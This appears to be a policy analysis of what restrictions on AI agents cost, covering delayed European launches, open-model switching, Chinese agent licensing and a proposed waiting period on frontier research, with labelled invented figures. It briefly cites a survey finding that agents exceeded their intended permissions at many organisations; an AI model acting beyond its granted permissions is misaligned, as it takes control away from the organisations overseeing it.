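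The effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Restrictions impose five kinds of burdens, which fall on different people and require different evidence to estimate.

| Cost | Who mainly bears it | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Users who wait; the supplier, which loses sales | Launch dates in places with and without the rule, including launches that came on time |
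| Compliance | Suppliers and deployers, then customers through higher prices | Staff hours and fees per product, by size of company |
| Lost uses | People whom the rule shuts out | Refused applications and missing features, and what people did instead |
| Switching to less restricted products | People who switch, and anyone their agents harm | Use of open or unapproved agents before and after the rule |
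| Changes in design | Users, for better or worse | Differences between the versions of a product sold in different places |

### Agents that reach Europe late

The best evidence on delay comes from Europe, where several agents have arrived weeks or months after their first release. OpenAI added computer use to Codex, its programming agent, on 16 April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026). In *Codex for almost everything*, OpenAI said only that users in the EU and UK would get it "soon". *Codex CLI in Europe* (2026) dates the European release to 16 June, 61 days later. Meta's assistant Muse launched in the US on 8 September and in the EU on 7 December, 90 days later, according to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026).

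Google's Gemini Spark, which can use a person's browser and saved passwords to run errands, reached more than 160 countries in July, but not the UK, Switzerland, Nigeria or the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours). *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google gave no reason. Europeans pay the same subscription prices without getting the feature. Apple is also withholding its rebuilt Siri from the EU, and blames a demand that it give rival assistants the same access to its devices as Siri has.

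The AI Act doesn't explain all of the delay. It doesn't apply in Switzerland or the UK, yet both got computer use in Codex on the same day as the EU. Data protection law is a more likely cause, because British and Swiss law resemble the EU's. Muse reached the UK two weeks before the EU, so at most about 14 days of its 90-day delay are specific to the EU, unless British law also delayed the UK launch. Some of the delay may be for commercial reasons, since companies often launch at home first and add translations and local partners later.

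These four products also don't show how often delays happen, because on-time launches don't make the news. The closest figure is in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026), which reports that 11% of advanced language model releases reached Europe later than the US or not at all. The rate for agents could well be higher, since they work inside people's mailboxes and accounts.

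Usage figures are harder to interpret than launch dates. OpenAI reported in October that Europeans' use of agents was growing but still trailed other markets (Hale, 2026, *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'*). OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in the finding. The gap may also reflect weaker demand in Europe.

Apple's case also shows that a delay can come with benefits. If the EU's demand succeeds, people will be able to choose a rival assistant that works as well on an iPhone as Siri does. Apple's customers have to wait now, but most of the benefit would go to other companies and their future customers.

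### What a 60-day delay costs

A delay's cost to users is roughly the number of users multiplied by the time each would save per day, the value of that time and the length of the delay in days. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 people would each save 20 minutes a day and that their time is worth $40 an hour. Each person loses $13.33 a day, so the group loses about $1.33 million a day, or $80 million over a 60-day delay. If people only use the agent on weekdays, the loss is about $57 million.

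The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss from accidents and misuse by more than $80 million. Cutting the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 10% to 1% would be enough, because it would reduce the expected loss by $90 million. A delay that only postponed the same risk would prevent much less, so the supplier has to use the 60 days to reduce the risk, for example by fixing a flaw that it couldn't have fixed after the launch.

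The estimate depends on the figure of 20 minutes saved, which has to exclude the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work. If the real saving is five minutes, the delay costs $20 million. METR's trials are a good reason not to rely on a supplier or a survey for the time saved.

A narrower rule can cost far less. If payments account for only two of the 20 minutes but cause most of the danger, delaying that one function by 60 days would cost $8 million, and users would still get the other 18 minutes on time.

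Even when a delay does more good than harm overall, it may harm different people from those it protects. The users lose $80 million, but much of the benefit could go to websites that their agents would have overloaded or strangers whose data the agents would have leaked. This is a fair reason for a rule, because users have little incentive to consider losses to others.

### When users switch to an open model

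The calculation changes if people use another agent instead of waiting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full delay would prevent $100 million of expected losses, or $1,000 per user. Suppose also that an open-weight agent is already available, but it saves people only 15 minutes a day and causes 50% more damage per user than the delayed agent would.

| Share of users who switch | Value of time lost | Losses prevented | Net result |
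|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 million | $100 million | $20 million gained |
| 20% | $68 million | $70 million | $2 million gained |
| 40% | $56 million | $40 million | $16 million lost |
| 60% | $44 million | $10 million | $34 million lost |

People who switch to the open agent recover most of the time they would have lost to the delay, but switching reduces the damage prevented faster than it reduces the lost time. Once about 22% of users switch, the delay's benefit no longer outweighs the time still lost, and beyond two thirds the delay causes more damage than it prevents. If the open agent were no more dangerous than the delayed one, the first threshold would be 50% instead of 22%.

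There are only anecdotes about how many people switch to open agents when a closed model is delayed. Good evidence would be a count of open agents running on company networks before and after a delay, or a comparison of downloads in places with and without one. Switching is probably common among programmers and rare among employees whose company controls what they can install. It also depends on whether a good substitute exists. Raschka measured the best new open model at 64 days behind closed ones in general ability, so a 60-day delay to a closed model would end at about the time an equally capable open one appeared. A six-month delay would leave users with an attractive alternative for most of the wait.

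### OpenClaw and agent phones in China

China restricted OpenClaw on official computers in March 2026 while some local officials were promoting it. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax had launched compatible tools. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, said adoption was outpacing the regulators.

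Use of agents seems to have kept growing. In September, China Economic Review's *Agents of the future* (2026) described China as fast becoming the leader in adopting them, but gave no figures. Continued growth would not show that the notices failed, because they covered only official computers, and much of the growth probably happened on home computers and in private companies. Testing whether the notices worked would require counting installations in government offices before and after March, though this count would miss any staff who switched to one of the compatible tools.

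National policy can also restrict and promote agents at the same time. The policy of May 2026 told officials to limit what agents may decide, but it also supports a target of more than 70% penetration for agents and smart devices by 2027, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Chinese commentary. When a government does both, the total number of users doesn't measure the effect of the restriction alone.

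Agent phones are a better case for judging delay because their approvals have dates. The first, a Nubia phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, got its network licence in late August 2026. Four more followed on 29 September, three from Honor and one from STEPX, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*. ByteDance had released a preview of the assistant in December 2025, almost nine months before the first approval, but some of that time may have gone into development or disputes with app owners rather than waiting for officials.

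Licensing didn't keep agent phones off the market, since five models have been approved, but the approvals don't show that buyers want the phones or that a licence makes buyers trust them. Chinese phone shipments fell 4.2% in the first half of the year, so makers needed a new selling point whatever the rules were. All five approvals also came before the stricter notice of 6 November, so only later models will reflect the cost of its extra tests. The effect of licensing would be much easier to judge if the ministry published how many phones it rejects and how long each application takes.

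### People without access to restricted models

In security work, the main loss from restricting access is that defenders miss flaws they would otherwise have found. By June, Anthropic's first Glasswing partners had found an average of about 200 serious flaws each. A similar company without access might have had just as many flaws but no comparable way to find them. Criminals without access couldn't find them as easily either, though, so the harm from exclusion is smaller than 200 unfixed flaws would suggest.

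A proper estimate would compare organisations with and without access on how quickly they repair their software and how often attackers break in. The existing evidence is a count of successes inside the programme and individual complaints from outside it, such as the security writer's complaint that Claude refused to help with malware.

Whole countries can lose access too. After the US government cut off foreigners from Claude Fable 5 in June, the British government began assessing how losing the best models would affect productivity and cyber defence, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The review shows that officials took the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure the damage. The restriction was brief, and many companies could have used an older model in the meantime.

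Large organisations usually cope best with losing access, since they can afford to apply for it or to hire people to do the work by hand. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act does little to spread the benefits of agents fairly. An access rule can make the distribution less fair unless the regulator counts refusals among small companies separately.

### Redesigned products

Some rules change a product instead of delaying it. When Codex gained computer use in Europe, OpenAI also released a feature that remembers a user's preferences and routines, but left it off by default in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland (*Now in Europe*). Users can switch it on, so those who know about the setting lose little. The share of Europeans who turn it on would show how much they value the feature.

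Since 2 August 2026, agents that phone people in the EU have had to say that they aren't human. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) describes a company whose whole product is affected. The disclosure takes a few seconds per call, but it could do much more harm to the business if restaurants started hanging up. Comparing the share of calls that end in a booking before and after the rule would help measure this effect. The company raised $1 billion nearly two months after the rule took effect, so investors evidently don't think it ruins the business, although they may be counting on customers outside Europe.

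Design changes can also make a restriction less effective. For example, suppliers may move shopping agents onto users' own computers because of the ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. An estimate based on suppliers' old designs could therefore overstate the restriction's effectiveness.

### Slowing development instead of use

All these examples concern what people can use. A late launch in Europe does little to slow research, because the developer already has the model and can use it to build the next one. Customers don't notice a restriction on research at first, but it delays every later model everywhere.

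Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a restriction at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which opposes a pause in AI development but argues for slowing down. The essay outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of progress. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During the wait, a developer couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people involved. By itself, it wouldn't stop the company from selling the model, so office workers could be using a better agent while the researchers who built it were still working with the old one.

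Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly short. It considers a case in which six more generations of models remain before AI reaches dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with the previous model.

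Suppose researchers using the old model progress at 80% of the speed they would with the new one. During a 60-day wait for the new one, they do 48 days' worth of work and lose 12 days. After six generations with the same wait, they are 72 days behind.

Forecasters have estimated the effect with a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to a later milestone |
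|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months, for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | not given | 126 days, for superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks for white-collar work; 37 days for superintelligence |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the estimates for superintelligence, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the others. Their agreement is weak evidence because both used versions of the same model. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for giving safety work time to catch up, and Gould and Bostock quote the hope that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".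 By these estimates, a 60-day wait would gain about four months.

The cost of slower research to ordinary users is also easy to misjudge. If each new generation saved the 100,000 office workers in the earlier example another five minutes a day, each would be worth about $333,000 a day to them. The first generation would arrive 12 days late, the second 24, and so on, up to 72 days for the sixth. The total cost of these delays would be $84 million, slightly more than that of the single 60-day launch delay, but spread over the whole period. A slowdown in research would also affect every user in the world, not just this group.

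The benefits are much harder to estimate in dollars, because Amodei's aim is to avoid losing control of AI, not to prevent wrong invoices. A regulator should consider whether to slow research separately from whether to delay access to existing agents. The danger of self-improving AI does not justify making an accountant wait for an agent that already exists, and the accountant's lost time is a poor guide to whether research should slow down.

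### Who can afford the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself at the public's expense. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." Sacks added that the plan couldn't work for the many small custom models that companies now build.

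Fixed costs are harder on small suppliers. A supplier with a million customers can recover the $174,000 cost of testing a payment agent by charging each customer 17 cents, while one with a thousand customers has to charge $174. Waiting for approval hurts a small company even more. A start-up with one product and enough cash for a year would use up a quarter of its money during a three-month wait, while a large competitor kept selling last year's version. If the approval tests were modelled on how the large company's product worked, the start-up might also have to redesign its own. Even if the large company had no bad motives, customers would then have fewer products to choose from and pay more for them, and useful work would be delayed.

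Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under those thresholds, the start-up would pay nothing directly, but it could still face costs if a large supplier passed on its own duties through contracts.

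Sacks's objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs, so they favour large companies unless the law exempts small ones. The waiting period would probably have the opposite effect, because it delays the company with the strongest model and gives rivals 60 to 90 days to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for a waiting period unless it expected the delay to fall on its rivals instead.

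VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and modify. Exempting those models from the law avoids burdening start-ups but makes it easier for users to switch to a less restricted product. Such switching is why the delay in the earlier example did more harm than good.

Sacks also warns that a US approval agency would "create long queues" and handicap American companies, because China would not accept the same limits. The claim about China is doubtful for agents, since China already licenses phones with built-in agents, while the US government's June 2026 order rejected mandatory licensing of models (Rivera, 2026, *Why we shouldn’t regulate AI into submission*).

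Rivera would have companies limit their agents' permissions instead of waiting for new laws. This is inexpensive and can start at once, but Rivera also cites a survey in which 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, so many companies evidently haven't done it properly on their own. Sacks's preferred alternative is product liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under liability, companies don't have to queue for approval or pay an application fee. But it compensates victims only after the harm, a small supplier may go bankrupt before paying, and it often doesn't cover purely financial losses. Amodei wants "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules", and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which quotes him.

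There is no direct evidence on which side is right about competition, because Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals. Kahn observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. That shows that rules and competition can coexist, but not how many more restaurants there would have been without the rules. For agents, useful measures would be the number of new suppliers each year, their prices and the share of applications from small companies.

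### Can rules speed adoption?

Rules might bring in buyers who would otherwise stay away. A hospital that wants to buy an agent, for example, can't easily judge whether it is safe. It could hire experts to test each product, but most hospitals would repeat the same tests, and many wouldn't bother. If a trusted body tested the agent once and published the results, every hospital could use them. With rules in place, the hospital's lawyers would also know what the law required, an insurer could set a premium, and a careful supplier would no longer lose sales to a careless one that made the same promises.

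Suppliers can benefit from certainty too. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had supported deregulation came to see the US government's improvised restrictions as worse than anything the previous administration had proposed. A company can plan for a known 60-day review, but not for an order that removes its best model from the market overnight, as happened to Anthropic in June. The Chinese lawyer Wang Xinrui similarly argues that settling common legal questions gives the industry stability.

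The gain has to be large or lasting to make up for a delay. If certification delayed access for the 100,000 users by 60 days but brought in 10% more users afterwards, the extra 10,000 would save about $133,000 worth of time a day. It would take 600 days to recover the $80 million lost to the delay, by which time several newer agents would have replaced the certified one. If certification brought in 50% more users, it would take 120 days.

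Nobody has shown that rules for agents have had an effect of either size. The rush to use OpenClaw suggests that many individuals don't wait for official reassurance. Banks and hospitals may behave differently, since they have more to lose. The evidence that some agents reach Europe late is stronger than the evidence that rules increase demand, but it doesn't show that the rules caused all of the delay.

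A regulator could learn more about a certificate's effects by introducing it in some regions or industries a few months before others. It would then compare how many organisations in each group bought an agent, how many used an uncertified or open one instead, and how much damage each kind of agent caused. The groups should be similar at the start, and the regulator should choose at random which goes first. Otherwise, the industries keenest on agents might volunteer to go first, and the regulator would credit the certificate with sales that would have happened anyway.
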